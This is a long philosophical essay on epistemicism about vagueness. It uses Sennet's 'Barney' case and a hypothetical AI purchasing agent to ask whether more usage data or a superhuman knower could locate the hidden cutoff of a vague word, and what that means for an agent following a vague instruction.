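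Dorr accepts that the printer either is or is not a large purchase, so to escape the argument for ignorance that he set out in response to Williamson, he cannot accept that the designer doesn't know which. He holds that it is indeterminate whether she knows that the printer is a large purchase, and indeterminate whether she knows that it is not. He admits that almost everyone who has written on the question finds it obvious that people do not know the answer in such cases. Anyone who agrees with them has to explain the designer's hesitation in some other way.

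### Barney and Jessica

In *Semantic plasticity and epistemicism*, Sennet grants the epistemicist a cutoff and uses an omniscient speaker to test the explanation of why nobody else knows where it is. In the imagined community, a person is rich if and only if they have at least $40,000. One member, Barney, can detect every use of "rich" and knows the rule that determines its meaning from its use. He is determined to keep the cutoff where it is, so whenever someone says something that would move it, he makes sure that somebody makes another remark that exactly cancels the effect.

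We can suppose, as before, that the rule is the median of what people say. If someone moves their line from $35,000 to $45,000, Barney gets someone above the median to give a figure below it, so the median stays at $40,000. Nobody else knows about the scheme. Jessica, another member of the community, correctly believes that the cutoff for "rich" is $40,000.

Sennet makes three claims about the case:

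1. "Rich" is not semantically plastic, because its cutoff could not easily have been different.
2. "Rich" is vague. Apart from Barney, people hesitate over someone with $40,000 just as they would in any other community.
3. Jessica does not know that the cutoff is $40,000.

Together, these claims are a serious problem for epistemicists who explain all vagueness by semantic plasticity. On Williamson's explanation, Jessica's true belief is not knowledge because the cutoff could easily have been $40,001 while she still believed it was $40,000. Barney has removed that possibility, yet she seems as ignorant as ever, so something else must explain her ignorance. Her ignorance looks just like ours, so whatever explains it might also explain ours, without plasticity being essential. Sennet finds it hard to believe that our margins for error would disappear if a "semantic God" like Barney took charge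 of our language.

Sennet also notes that Barney could hardly hold "rich" in place without doing something about "poor", since nobody can be both, and perhaps about "wealthy" too. He suggests imagining a tribe with fewer words and fewer connections between them. The difficulty Barney's case raises does not depend on the details of the story, though. Mahtani had already objected that some quantities stay fixed across all the close cases, and Barney's scheme is one way a cutoff could stay fixed.

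### Four replies to the puzzle

Domosławski describes four ways an epistemicist could respond, and judges that the puzzle does not refute the theory but forces its defenders to say more clearly what plasticity is supposed to explain.

An epistemicist could insist that "rich" is still plastic. Barney might have chosen to hold the cutoff at $41,000, or he might have given up the scheme, and Jessica knows nothing that rules out either possibility. If those cases count as close, her belief is not safe. This reply is consistent with Williamson's view that nobody can specify which cases are close without relying on judgements about knowledge, but that circularity also makes it weak. Sennet complains that circular explanations do not explain much, and Domosławski thinks this one could at most leave it unclear whether the epistemicist has a problem. We can also stipulate that Barney had been holding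 the cutoff at $40,000 for decades and that nothing could have changed his mind. It would then be hard to maintain that the cutoff could easily have been elsewhere.

A more promising reply relies less on plasticity. Domosławski calls the epistemicist who gives it "Non-Ambitious". On this view, Jessica is ignorant because she is insensitive to language, and Barney's scheme doesn't change that. Usually we can show that such a person is ignorant by pointing out that the cutoff could easily have moved without her noticing. Barney's scheme rules out that argument, but we can still show that her belief is unsafe because of how she formed it. She guessed $40,000, and by guessing in the same way she could easily have arrived at $40,001 while the cutoff stayed where it was. Similarly, the onlooker's belief about the leaves would be unsafe even if the tree could not have had a different number of them.

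If epistemicists accepted this reply, they would lose the simplicity of explaining every borderline case by a shift in meaning, as they like to do. "Definitely" would also become harder to define, because the definition would have to cover mistakes that people could make by the same method as well as shifts in what a sentence expresses. Domosławski is not sure that Williamson could accept the reply, since Williamson sometimes appeals to methods but also seems to want plasticity to play a part in every case.

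Another difficulty is that an appeal to method can explain why Jessica does not know the cutoff for "rich" without explaining what makes the word vague. Domosławski mentions a person who has two red balls and names the one on the left "Phil". A stranger who guesses which ball is Phil may be right, but he doesn't know, because he could easily have picked the other ball by guessing in the same way. Like Jessica, he is ignorant of a fact about language, yet "Phil" is not vague. Still, only the explanation of Jessica's ignorance matters to whether anyone could find the cutoff. That explanation places the obstacle in her way of forming beliefs, which a better-placed knower need not share.

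An epistemicist could also give up safety and explain ignorance by what happens in normal cases. Domosławski compares Barney's community to a fragile vase protected by a god, who solidifies the surrounding air if someone throws a rock at the vase and softens the floor if it falls. The vase would not break, but many philosophers still call it fragile because it is disposed to break, though strange circumstances prevent it from doing so. Likewise, "rich" is disposed to shift with use, though Barney prevents it from shifting. An example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard shows how this could explain ignorance. A man reads the temperature from a broken thermometer, and a demon adjusts the heating to match the reading. His belief could not easily have been false, but he seems not to know the temperature, because in cases at least as normal as his there is no demon and the reading is wrong.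 Similarly, there are cases at least as normal as Jessica's in which nobody controls "rich" and its cutoff is not $40,000.

Sennet is not persuaded by the comparison. He says that if he were selling such vases, he would advertise how hard they are to break and demonstrate it by bouncing them. He also changes the story so that nobody runs a scheme. Instead, whenever one person's remark would shift the cutoff, another member of the community happens to make a remark that cancels it. Domosławski answers that a community that kept the cutoff at $40,001 would be at least as normal as this one, so Jessica still would not know. But he is not convinced by the approach based on normality, and he lists issues it would have to address. Nobody can know something false, so the cases that count must always include the actual one, however odd it is. Some theories based on normality also imply the KK principle,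 which would leave epistemicists without their explanation of why it is vague where borderline cases begin.

Finally, an epistemicist could deny that "rich" is vague in Barney's community. Everyone except Barney takes it to be vague, but they could be wrong. The philosopher W. D. Hart argued that "heap" has a sharp boundary that we can know, because the smallest stable heap of sand has four grains, three at the bottom and one on top. If he was right, people who took "heap" to be vague were mistaken. Or suppose that someone long ago introduced "bald" for people with 1,000 hairs or fewer, and everyone later forgot this. Domosławski thinks that the word might keep that exact cutoff, at least for a while, even though speakers would treat it as we treat "bald". They would be relying on a good rule of thumb, that words which seem vague usually are. On this view, Jessica's ignorance is like the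 stranger's ignorance about Phil, because she does not know which boundary Barney favours.

Domosławski recommends this last reply to epistemicists who want to keep safety and also hold that every vague word is plastic. The reply is consistent, but it implausibly requires two explanations of Jessica's ignorance. If Barney starts his scheme on a Monday, then on Sunday "rich" is still vague, and Jessica does not know the cutoff because it could easily have shifted. On Monday the word is no longer vague, so her ignorance has a different explanation. Yet she holds the same belief on the basis of the same guess, and nothing she could notice has changed. The Non-Ambitious epistemicist can explain her ignorance on both days by saying that her method was never good enough.

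### What Barney knows and what he can tell others

Domosławski says that "rich" is not semantically plastic *for Barney*, because its cutoff could not easily have been different without his knowing. But Barney can both detect and control the cutoff, and he needs only the first ability to know where it is. If he abandoned his scheme but went on listening to everyone, and a change in use moved the cutoff to $40,001, he would notice and work out the new cutoff. In Sennet's altered story, by contrast, the remarks cancel each other without anyone's help, and the cutoff stays still but remains hidden from everyone.

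According to Domosławski, if Barney announces that he is keeping the cutoff for "rich" at $40,000, the others are in a position to know it too. Relying on the person who holds the meaning fixed is a safe way to learn it. Jessica would not have to track how the whole community uses "rich" or understand the use-to-meaning rule, just as someone can learn a mountain's height from a surveyor without being able to measure it.

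The same should be true if Barney only observes. If the cutoff had been $40,001, he would have announced that figure, and Jessica would have believed him. Her knowledge would go out of date when the cutoff moved, unless he kept her informed. Sennet acknowledges that an omniscient being could tell us what amount divides the rich from the rest, and that we would then be immune to the effects of plasticity. He sets such cases aside to focus on methods for which plasticity might make a difference, though he admits he is not sure how to specify those methods. The cases he sets aside are the important ones for a community deciding whether to consult a superhuman knower, because if one knower could find the cutoff, everyone with good reason to trust it could learn the cutoff too.

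Domosławski thinks that people would no longer treat "rich" as vague after Barney's announcement, since they would know its boundary. Even if Barney revealed the scheme but kept the figure secret, they would probably stop regarding the word as vague and think it had a definite boundary that they had not yet discovered.

Merricks (2001) argues more generally in *Varieties of Vagueness* that if the vagueness of "bald" consists in ignorance, removing the ignorance removes the vagueness. Suppose there is a determinate fact about whether "bald" describes a certain man, Harry. If we all knew that fact, we would all know whether Harry was bald, and he would no longer be a borderline case. Merricks notes that epistemicists often think people cannot remove this ignorance, but he says the conclusion follows even if removing it is impossible in practice.

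Like Weatherson, Merricks thinks that on such a theory a case can be vague for one person and not for another. Someone with $40,000 could then be a borderline case of "rich" for Jessica but a clear one for Barney, even while the two are talking to each other. Sennet is more inclined to treat a word's vagueness as a property it has in a whole community, whatever a particular member can discern. In Sennet's terms, Barney knows the exact boundary of a vague word before he makes his announcement, while in Merricks's terms the word is already not vague for him. What Barney knows is the same under either description. An epistemicist who defined vagueness as ignorance that nobody could remove would have to conclude that "rich" had never been vague, but that wouldn't make its cutoff any harder for Barney to find.

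### Finding a boundary and fixing one

Barney finds the cutoff at $40,000 and then fixes it there. These are different achievements. If he had only been trying to find the cutoff and had come to believe it was $41,000, he would have been wrong, because it would still have been $40,000. But if he had set out to fix it at $41,000, and had arranged enough remarks to move it there, the cutoff would have been $41,000.

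Setting a cutoff requires influence rather than the knowledge needed to find one. To move a cutoff as subtly as Barney does, a person would also need to know the rule by which use determines meaning, but there are much cruder ways, such as announcing a definition that everyone adopts.

An announcement can make it hard to tell whether the speaker found a cutoff or created one, because what people hear about a word affects how they use it. Suppose the purchasing agent tells everyone at the designer's company that large purchases start at $500. The staff accept this, and from then on they call an order large exactly when it costs $500 or more. If their use determines what the words mean in the company, the agent's statement may now be true even if it wasn't true at first. An agent that had guessed $480 could have brought about the same agreement on that figure, so the staff's agreement is no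 evidence that the agent had found the cutoff.

To test whether the agent found an existing cutoff, we would have to look at the time before the announcement. The agent's figure should have depended on where the cutoff already was, so that the agent would have announced $501 if the cutoff had been $501. Later agreement on a figure can't show what the designer meant if she gave her instruction before anyone had heard it. Even if everyone in the company now uses "large purchase" with a cutoff of $480, the cutoff may have been $500 when she spoke.

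Barney would pass this test because he knows all the facts about how words are used and the rule by which use determines meaning. He has this knowledge by stipulation, but a real agent would have to learn it from evidence.

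## Would vastly more data about usage reveal the boundary?

An agent that had to find the cutoff for itself would need two things that Barney already has: the use facts and the use-to-meaning rule. The use facts are the facts about how speakers apply "large purchase" and are disposed to apply it. The rule is whatever relation takes those facts as input and settles what the words mean, including their cutoff. Data about usage can supply many of the use facts, but it is much less clear that data can supply the rule.

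Williamson claims that meaning can't differ without some difference in use. The philosopher Rosanna Keefe compares this to a university's rule that identical exam scripts must receive identical marks. She points out that such a rule doesn't fix the line between a pass and a fail. Someone who had read every script but never seen a mark could not work out the pass mark.

### A chaotic rule

In *Vagueness*, Williamson says that there is no algorithm for calculating meaning from use, and that meaning may depend on use "in an unsurveyably chaotic way". He adds that rival theories offer no recipe either, and that we have no reason to suppose one must exist.

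Chaos here means extreme sensitivity to small differences, as in Williamson's comparison with the weather. If meaning depends chaotically on use, an agent who knows 99.9 per cent of the facts about use might be no closer to the cutoff than one who knows half of them. More data would help much more if a rule such as the median set the cutoff, since a nearly complete record of shoppers' answers would usually give nearly the right figure.

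Chaos alone would not stop a knower that had all the facts about use and the rule, because the knower could calculate the cutoff exactly. But chaos would be a serious obstacle for any agent that learned about use from samples, as every agent trained on text does.

Critics object that nobody could learn a language whose meanings depended chaotically on use. The epistemicist can answer that people learn the clear cases, which stay clear when use changes a little. A child can learn to call a house a large purchase and a pencil a small one without knowing the cutoff. If the rule by which use determines meaning is chaotic, the chaos must be limited to borderline cases.

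### What a corpus leaves out

Language models' training text contains only some of the use facts. Epistemicists also count dispositions, including how people *would* describe purchases they have never discussed. Probably nobody has ever written down whether a $517 order of printer toner is a large purchase for a firm of five people. The gaps are likely to be widest around the cutoff, because people in borderline cases tend to avoid both "yes" and "no" and say something more helpful, like Dorr's woman looking at the two-thirds-full glass. The agent could fill some gaps by asking people, but it couldn't ask about every combination of price, buyer and occasion, and its questions might change how people use the words.

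Written sentences also leave out circumstances that affect how people understand them. In experiments that *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews, participants took the same expressions of probability to mean a higher chance when the event was common and, among equally common events, when the consequences were more severe. Similarly, an agent that finds "a large purchase" in an old email may have no way to learn the sender's budget.

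A corpus also doesn't show how much each speaker's usage counts toward the meaning. Suppose five people put the line for a large purchase at $400, $450, $500, $600 and $700, and the median sets the cutoff. If everyone counts equally, the cutoff is $500. If the two who gave the highest figures are bookkeepers, and bookkeepers count twice, it is $600. Someone who posts every day contributes far more text to a corpus than someone who rarely writes, but meaning need not depend on speakers in those proportions. It may even be unclear who belongs to the speech community, since Williamson accepts that this notion is vague.

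Some of the relevant use may not have happened yet. Henry Jackman's *Temporal Externalism and Epistemic Theories of Vagueness* (2004) challenges the assumption that only past and present use settles what a word means now. If later use counts too, and English speakers come to agree over the next decade that large purchases start at $600, then $600 may already be the cutoff, even though nobody could find that figure in today's text. An agent might predict how usage will develop, but if people heard the prediction, it could influence that usage.

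Even if an agent had a full list of the words people chose, it would still have to interpret the list. In *Explaining vague language*, Égré and Spector (2024) criticise the economist Barton Lipman's account, on which a word's meaning is just the set of situations in which speakers use it, and a language is vague if speakers sometimes use one word and sometimes another for the same thing. Égré and Spector imagine people who call a square a "rhombus" half the time and a "rectangle" the other half. These people seem to behave just like speakers who waver between "tall" and "short" for a man of middling height. But a square is clearly both a rhombus and a rectangle, so it is not a borderline case of either word. Égré and Spector conclude that a theory of vagueness needs an account of what makes sentences true, as well as a record of when people use them.

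An agent could tell the two cases apart with other evidence, for example by asking whether a square is both a rhombus and a rectangle. So the example doesn't refute the claim that use as a whole settles meaning, but it shows that an agent can't infer meanings just from how often people choose one word over another.

### From ten thousand judgments to a million

Suppose that none of these gaps exists. The agent can ask as many competent speakers as it likes whether a purchase of *x* dollars is large for the designer's company, every speaker counts equally, and later use is irrelevant. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Let the share of speakers who call the purchase large be

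*p*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*x* − 500)/100)).

Suppose the share of speakers who call a purchase large follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for yes-or-no answers, with a midpoint of $500 and a scale of $100. Then half of the speakers call a $500 purchase large, about 73 per cent call a $600 purchase large, and fewer than 1 per cent call a $12 box of pens a large purchase.

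The agent knows the scale and wants to estimate the midpoint, so it asks 10,000 people about purchases very close to $500. The share who answer "large" will have a standard error (the typical error due to chance in sampling) of half a percentage point. Near its midpoint the curve rises by a quarter of a percentage point per dollar, so the standard error of the midpoint is $2. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of judgments, so a million judgments reduce it to $0.20 and 400 million reduce it to one cent.

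But the midpoint is the cutoff only if the rule puts the cutoff where half of the speakers agree. Other rules give other cutoffs for exactly the same use facts:

| Share of speakers who must call a purchase large | Cutoff, to the nearest dollar |
|---|---|
| Half | $500 |
| 60 per cent | $541 |
| Two thirds | $569 |
| 90 per cent | $720 |

With a million judgments, the agent could estimate every figure in the table with a standard error of 20 cents, but it would still not know which figure was the cutoff. The $41 gap between the first two depends on how much speakers disagree, and it stays the same however many speakers the agent asks. If speakers disagreed much less, and the scale was $10, the cutoffs for half and for two thirds would be only $7 apart.

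More judgments do not help the agent choose between the rules, because the rules give the same verdict on every clear case. Under every rule, the pens are not a large purchase and the $300,000 machine is. The rules differ only on purchases between $500 and $720, which a substantial minority of speakers would decline to call large. Asking the speakers which verdict is correct there would not help, since they don't know either.

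Fine resolution would not help either. An agent that used the 60 per cent rule when the correct rule was a simple majority could detect every shift in the midpoint, but its figure would always be $41 too high.

### Could a better theorist infer the rule?

A machine-learning system often learns an unknown rule from examples that pair inputs with correct outputs. Here each example would pair a word's pattern of use with its cutoff. Nobody knows the correct cutoff for even one vague word. Precise words have known cutoffs, but they don't help to choose between possible rules. Nearly everyone calls a thirteen-year-old a teenager and almost nobody calls a twelve-year-old one, so a rule that requires half of speakers to apply the word and a rule that requires nine tenths both put the cutoff at thirteen.

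A superhuman theorist might instead infer the rule from general principles such as simplicity, as scientists sometimes do when two theories fit the same observations. Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025) relied on simplicity in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, which explicitly adopts Williamson's epistemicism. They used 16,800 judgments by native English speakers, who rated how well "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago" fitted six kinds of event, from brushing one's teeth to getting married, at seven distances in time.

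Kenneweg and colleagues compared two statistical models of these judgments. One had a separate curve for each of the 24 pairs of expression and event, which took 48 fitted numbers. The other combined a component for the expression with a component for the event, and needed only 14. The models predicted the judgments about equally well, so they preferred the second because it was simpler and easier to extend.

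That was a reasonable choice between models of how people answer. Later surveys can also support such a model if it correctly predicts what people will say about new events. But two use-to-meaning rules based on the same facts about use make no competing predictions about what people will say, so no later survey could confirm that the simpler one was correct. Although the study assumed sharp boundaries, it produced probabilities that an expression applies, with no date at which "recently" stops applying.

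If Williamson is right about chaos, the rule might still be simple, because a chaotic system can follow simple equations. But relying on simplicity would be risky in another way, since a small error in a theorist's version of the rule could produce a large error in the cutoff.

The principle of charity looks more promising. Under this principle, an interpreter should prefer an interpretation on which speakers are mostly right. In the example, most speakers call any purchase above $500 large, and most decline to call any purchase below $500 large. A cutoff of $500 therefore makes as many of their judgments true as possible.

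This treats all mistakes as equally serious, however. Suppose that failing to call a large purchase large is twice as bad as calling a small one large, and that a share *p* of speakers call a certain purchase large. If the purchase counts as large, the other 1 − *p* make the worse mistake, for a weighted total of 2(1 − *p*). If it counts as not large, the share *p* make the lesser mistake, for a weighted total of *p*. The two totals are equal when *p* is two thirds, so the most charitable cutoff is $569. If calling a small purchase large is twice as bad instead, the most charitable cutoff is about $431, where one third of speakers agree. To apply the principle, an interpreter needs to know how to weigh mistakes, and it is not obvious that the facts about use settle this.

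An interpreter could also try to maximise speakers' knowledge instead of their true beliefs. But if epistemicists are right, then wherever the cutoff lies, judgments close to it are not knowledge, so maximising knowledge would do little to show exactly where it is.

Natural kinds do not help set a boundary between prices, and Williamson's default of falsehood settles only exact ties. If exactly half of the speakers call a $500 purchase large, then by this default it is not large, but the default does not settle whether 55 per cent agreement would be enough to make it large.

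Dorr, who questions whether the default could break every tie, also cites an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom about the number *i*, one of the two square roots of −1 (the other is −*i*). If mathematicians swapped the two throughout their work, all their theorems would still be true, so nothing in their use of the symbol seems to favour one root over the other. Even with every mathematical text ever written, a theorist would be no closer to knowing which root "*i*" refers to. Candidate cutoffs for "large purchase" are not symmetrical in this way, since $541 and $569 differ in many respects, and the theorist's difficulty is knowing which of these matter.

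Critics can add that the principles are vague too. "Simple", "charitable" and "enough" all have borderline cases. If epistemicism is true, each of these words also has a hidden cutoff, and a theorist who needed to know exactly how much simplicity was enough would first have to find it. But a vague principle can still decide a clear case. If one rule were far simpler than all its rivals and no worse in other respects, the vagueness of "simple" would not matter. The majority rule is arguably simpler than the 60 per cent rule, but the real rule may be very different from both, and nobody has shown that one candidate is clearly the best.

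In *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, Endicott (1997) objects to locating a boundary this way. He argues that if a community settled the boundaries of its words by a kind of social choice, a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow would show that those boundaries could not have a precise location. Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking conditions.

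An epistemicist can reply that some methods of combining judgments still give definite results by breaking one of Arrow's conditions, and that the actual rule that determines meaning from use may break one too. Arrow's theorem also assumes that people may rank the options in any order. If the number of speakers is odd and each prefers cutoffs nearer to their own figure, the median figure beats any other in a majority vote between the two. So the theorem does not rule out a precise cutoff, but it makes it harder to argue that one rule must be correct because it is the only reasonable way to combine people's judgments, since theorists can reasonably disagree about which condition to give up.

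### How language models use vague words

Language models have learned from far more text than any person could read, so their use of vague words gives some idea of what more data can achieve. Recent studies have tested these models mainly on words for probability, quantity and degree.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven expressions, ranging from "impossible" to "certain". They asked each model each question ten times and compared the averages with a benchmark drawn from 20 earlier studies of people. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people do, and almost matched the human figures for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and about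 37 for people.

The human average for "possible", 37 percent, illustrates the problem about the rule. According to studies that Petridis and colleagues cite, people divide into those who take the word to mean a probability near zero and those who take it to mean one near 50 percent, so the average describes neither group. The models' average is close to the second group's reading, so whether they have misunderstood the word depends on how the rule treats a divided community.

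The models also came closer than people to treating "likely" and "unlikely" as exact opposites, in which case their figures would add up to 100. The human averages add up to 85 and the models' to about 96, so the models' usage is not an exact record of how people speak.

In another test, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then separately asked what number that word represented. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by about 4.5 points on average. Four smaller models had average errors above 25 points, which is worse than always answering 50. The test measures whether a model is consistent with itself, and a perfectly consistent model could still put every boundary in the wrong place.

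In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected people's numerical ratings of 115 expressions of uncertainty, with an average of 336 ratings for each. They had models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 answer questions while expressing uncertainty in words, then fitted a number to each expression according to whether the answers were correct, rather than asking the models what the expressions meant. They report that models often attach much less uncertainty to "possible" than people do.

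This agrees with the other study's finding about "possible", but the two methods measure different things. A model might answer "51" when asked what "possible" means, yet be right 80 per cent of the time when it calls an answer possible. A theorist who wanted to know what "possible" means in the model's usage would have to decide which figure matters, and more answers from the model would not settle that.

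The same difficulty arises with words for quantity. In *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) had 203 people rate the accuracy of statements such as "There are many apples in the image" for 1,089 images, each showing between 2 and 100 objects. They compared the 20,300 ratings with the behaviour of five models that process both images and text. In the first experiment, they measured the probability each model assigned to each statement as a description of the image. LLaVA-OneVision's probabilities matched the human ratings best, with correlations of 0.52 for "many" and 0.54 for "a lot of", where 1 would be a perfect linear match. InstructBLIP's correlations were all close to zero.

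Wong and colleagues then asked the models to rate the statements on a scale, as the human participants had done. Two of the models generally failed to give numbers, and most of the others' ratings fell at the ends of the scale. The ratings also did not match how likely the same models were to produce the statements. The models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, so their weak correlations are poor evidence about the best current models. But the difference between judging and producing still matters for the use facts, because if speakers' verdicts about "many" differ from the way they use it in conversation, the use-to-meaning rule has to specify how much each counts.

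A purchasing agent has to act on vague words as well as interpret them. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, ran 6,620 trials in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to turn an instruction into an exact percentage. In one set of trials, the instruction was that architects should spend "slightly", "drastically" or some other amount "more time on innovation". With the model's randomness set to zero, ten such words produced only five different medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave a median of 50 per cent, and "moderately" gave 45. When the instruction also gave the current share as 75 per cent, the median was 80 per cent for all ten words.

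Tabach tested only one model and had no human answers for comparison, so we can't tell whether people would have kept the words further apart. The experiment does show how easily a model can produce an exact figure. The model chose 50 per cent in all thirty "slightly" trials that gave no current share, but that doesn't show it had discovered exactly how much "slightly more" is.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, warn that people may rely on such answers too readily. They describe how a model can settle on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, which gives borderline cases a definite label and hides the fact that they are borderline. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books that depicted "sex acts". An epistemicist would deny that several boundaries for a vague word could all be correct,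 but can agree with Gur-Arieh and colleagues that a model may label a borderline case without having discovered anything about it.

### Agreement with people in borderline cases

A close match between a model's judgments and people's is good evidence that the model has learned many of the use facts. It can probably identify the clear cases and predict roughly how agreement among speakers falls between them. This doesn't show that it can locate the cutoff, because predicting people's judgments doesn't require any estimate of where the cutoff lies.

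In *The Language of Generalization*, Tessler and Goodman (2019) built a statistical model that predicts whether people will accept a generalisation. Most people accept "Robins lay eggs" but not "Robins are female", although only about half of all robins fit either description. In their theory, a generalisation is true if the property is common enough in the category to exceed some threshold. They don't estimate the threshold. They treat all possible thresholds as equally likely and average over them, taking into account what people already believe about how common the property is in other categories. The model's predictions very closely matched people's answers about categories, habits and causes.

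A knower that had found the cutoff might even agree with people less often than one that hadn't. Suppose that in the logistic example the correct rule requires 60 per cent agreement, so the cutoff is about $541. About 55 per cent of speakers call a $520 purchase large. An agent that knew the cutoff would say the purchase was not large, and most people would disagree. An agent that had only learned to give the majority's answer would call it large, so researchers who tested for agreement with people would rank it above the agent that knew the cutoff.

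## What follows for an AI that tries to follow one designer's vague intention?

The purchasing agent has to follow an instruction that one person gave on one occasion, which sounds like a smaller problem than finding out what "large purchase" means in English generally. The agent may have all her emails and a record of every order she approved, and unlike a theorist studying a whole language, it can ask her what she meant.

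### What would fix the cutoff in her instruction?

The cutoff might come from the public meaning of her words. She presumably meant by "large" what other English speakers mean by it, just as someone who orders a pint of beer gets the standard measure without knowing how many millilitres that is. It might also depend on the context, such as the state of her company's accounts and what she had been discussing when she gave the instruction. Or it might come from her dispositions, meaning what she would say about each possible order and which orders would annoy her if the agent placed them without asking.

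The public meaning of her words and her own dispositions can set different cutoffs. Suppose English usage, applied to a company like hers, puts the cutoff at $500, while her own reactions put it nearer $470. If the public meaning decides, the agent needs data about all English speakers and the rule that determines meaning from use, so having only one person to obey doesn't help. If her dispositions decide, the agent has far fewer facts to learn, and it might learn most of them by observing her closely.

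It would still need a rule for deriving a cutoff from those facts. Suppose she draws the line at $430 when she is tired, at $470 on an ordinary morning, and at $560 just after looking at a healthy set of accounts. The cutoff could be the middle figure ($470), the average (about $487), or the figure she gives when she is best informed ($560).

A cutoff determined by fewer facts may even be less stable. When one shopper in a thousand changes her mind, the median hardly moves. But if the cutoff depends on one person's dispositions, a bad night's sleep might move it by tens of dollars. On Williamson's explanation, the designer would then need a wider margin for error about her own intention than about the public word.

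### Did she mean any exact amount?

Some philosophers deny that her intention has a cutoff. Schiffer (2017) argues in *Gricean Semantics and Vague Speaker-Meaning* that people who use vague words do not mean anything exact. In his example, Tom is in a park when a woman comes by calling for Billy, and he tells her, "A boy was here a little while ago." If Tom had meant something exact, "here" would have referred to an area with exact edges and "a little while ago" to a period with an exact beginning and end.

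Schiffer gives three reasons why Tom could not have referred to such an area. First, Tom did not want to talk about any exact area. He was confident that a small boy had been within four metres of him in the last ten minutes, and that was enough. Second, he knew that the woman could not tell which of countless almost identical areas he had in mind, and speakers don't normally try to refer to something they know their hearers cannot identify. Third, he had no way of thinking about one of these areas that distinguished it from imperceptibly different ones, so he could not have said exactly which area he meant if someone had asked.

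Schiffer draws the same conclusion about the beliefs and intentions that led Tom to speak. If he is right, the designer had no exact amount in mind before she gave her instruction, just as there was none in her words.

An epistemicist could answer that Tom referred to an exact area by thinking of it as whatever area his word "here" picked out. Schiffer replies that something other than Tom's intentions would then have to pick out the area, and he can't see what could. The answer looks better for a word with a public meaning that speakers can borrow. Someone might know that "boy" applies to boys without knowing the exact age, in milliseconds, at which a male stops being one. But Schiffer points out that the boundary of "boy" shifts between uses. An eighteen-year-old can be the tallest boy on his school's basketball team, though he would not normally buy his clothes in the boys' department.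 Schiffer concludes that no single property is the meaning of "boy". He accepts that this does not refute epistemicism by itself, since each use of the word could have its own hidden boundary.

On this epistemicist view, the agent's task is harder. If "large purchase" has one cutoff in the designer's instruction and another in her emails to her accountant, the emails are only indirect evidence about the instruction. The agent may have thousands of examples of how she uses the words, but she gave the instruction only once.

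In *How to Resist Epistemicism*, MacFarlane (2019) also argues against hidden boundaries. He starts from the idea that speakers intend their hearers to recognise what they mean, but grants that this idea alone doesn't threaten epistemicism. People can understand the claim that one skyscraper is taller than another without knowing either height. They could understand "George is tall" in the same way, as the claim that George's height exceeds the threshold for tallness, whatever that is.

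The trouble is that vague words are flexible. MacFarlane imagines eleven apples on a table, from 52 to 92 millimetres across. A speaker can ask for "the large apple", counting only the biggest as large, or for "a few of the large apples", counting several as large, and both uses are correct. So if there is a threshold, it depends partly on the speaker's purposes. But speakers rarely have a threshold in mind, so hearers cannot identify it as the one the speaker intended. They could think of it only as "the threshold that governs this context", which MacFarlane considers too little to count as understanding. He compares it to hearing someone say "That's a nice one" with no clue which object she means.

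The comparison is not quite fair to the epistemicist. A person who hears "That's a nice one" has no idea what the speaker is talking about, but the agent knows that the designer's instruction covers the $300,000 machine and not the pens. People could communicate well enough using such clear cases, even if the exact boundary stayed hidden. MacFarlane can still ask what a threshold that nobody could know contributes to an account of how people communicate. It may contribute nothing, but the epistemicist believes in it because of the argument from logic.

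### What would asking her settle?

Suppose the agent asks the designer where large purchases begin, and she says "$500". Even if that is correct, she may not know it, because her knowledge of her own intention is also subject to a margin for error. If the agent keeps asking, it will mainly learn what she tends to say.

The designer's answer may also set a new boundary instead of reporting the old one. MacFarlane thinks it must, because when a conversation requires an exact threshold, the participants decide on one rather than discover it. An epistemicist thinks there was an old cutoff to discover, but can agree that her answer replaced it.

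The new cutoff applies only from then on. If the agent bought a $510 desk the day before without asking, her answer doesn't settle whether it disobeyed her, because the cutoff may have been $530 at that point.

The agent would do better to ask, "May I buy this desk?" The designer can answer without knowing the cutoff, because she has the authority to decide. She told the agent to ask this about large purchases and didn't forbid it to ask about small ones, so the agent obeys her by asking about a doubtful order whether or not the order is large.

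Some vague instructions have no safe option like this. If she had told the agent to pay small invoices at once and hold back large ones, it would risk disobeying her whether it paid a $500 invoice or held it back.

### An agent that cannot find the cutoff

Asking takes up the designer's time, so the agent has to decide when it is worthwhile. Suppose the agent cannot find the cutoff and spreads its credence (its degree of confidence) evenly over the amounts from $400 to $600. Asking costs 1 unit, and overstepping, which means making a large purchase without asking, costs 20. For an order of *x* dollars in this range, the probability that the purchase is large is (*x* − 400)/200, so the expected cost of buying without asking is

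20 × (*x* − 400)/200 = (*x* − 400)/10.

This equals the cost of asking when *x* is 410, so the agent should ask about anything above $410.

| Price | Probability that the purchase is large | Expected cost of buying without asking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $405 | 2.5% | 0.5 | Buy |
| $410 | 5% | 1 | Either |
| $450 | 25% | 5 | Ask |
| $500 | 50% | 10 | Ask |

The agent starts asking once the chance that the purchase is large reaches 5 per cent, because overstepping is twenty times as bad as asking. If the cutoff is in fact $500, it will ask about many orders it could have placed on its own.

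Finding the cutoff would save the agent those questions. For a $450 order, the agent would have a 75 per cent chance of learning that it didn't need to ask, so the information is worth 0.75 units. It can never be worth more than 1 unit per order, because the agent can always ask instead. A superhuman ability to find cutoffs would therefore be of little use to the designer while she is easy to reach. It would be worth more if she were hard to reach. If asking meant a loss of 10 units, the agent would buy without asking up to $500, where it would have an even chance of overstepping.

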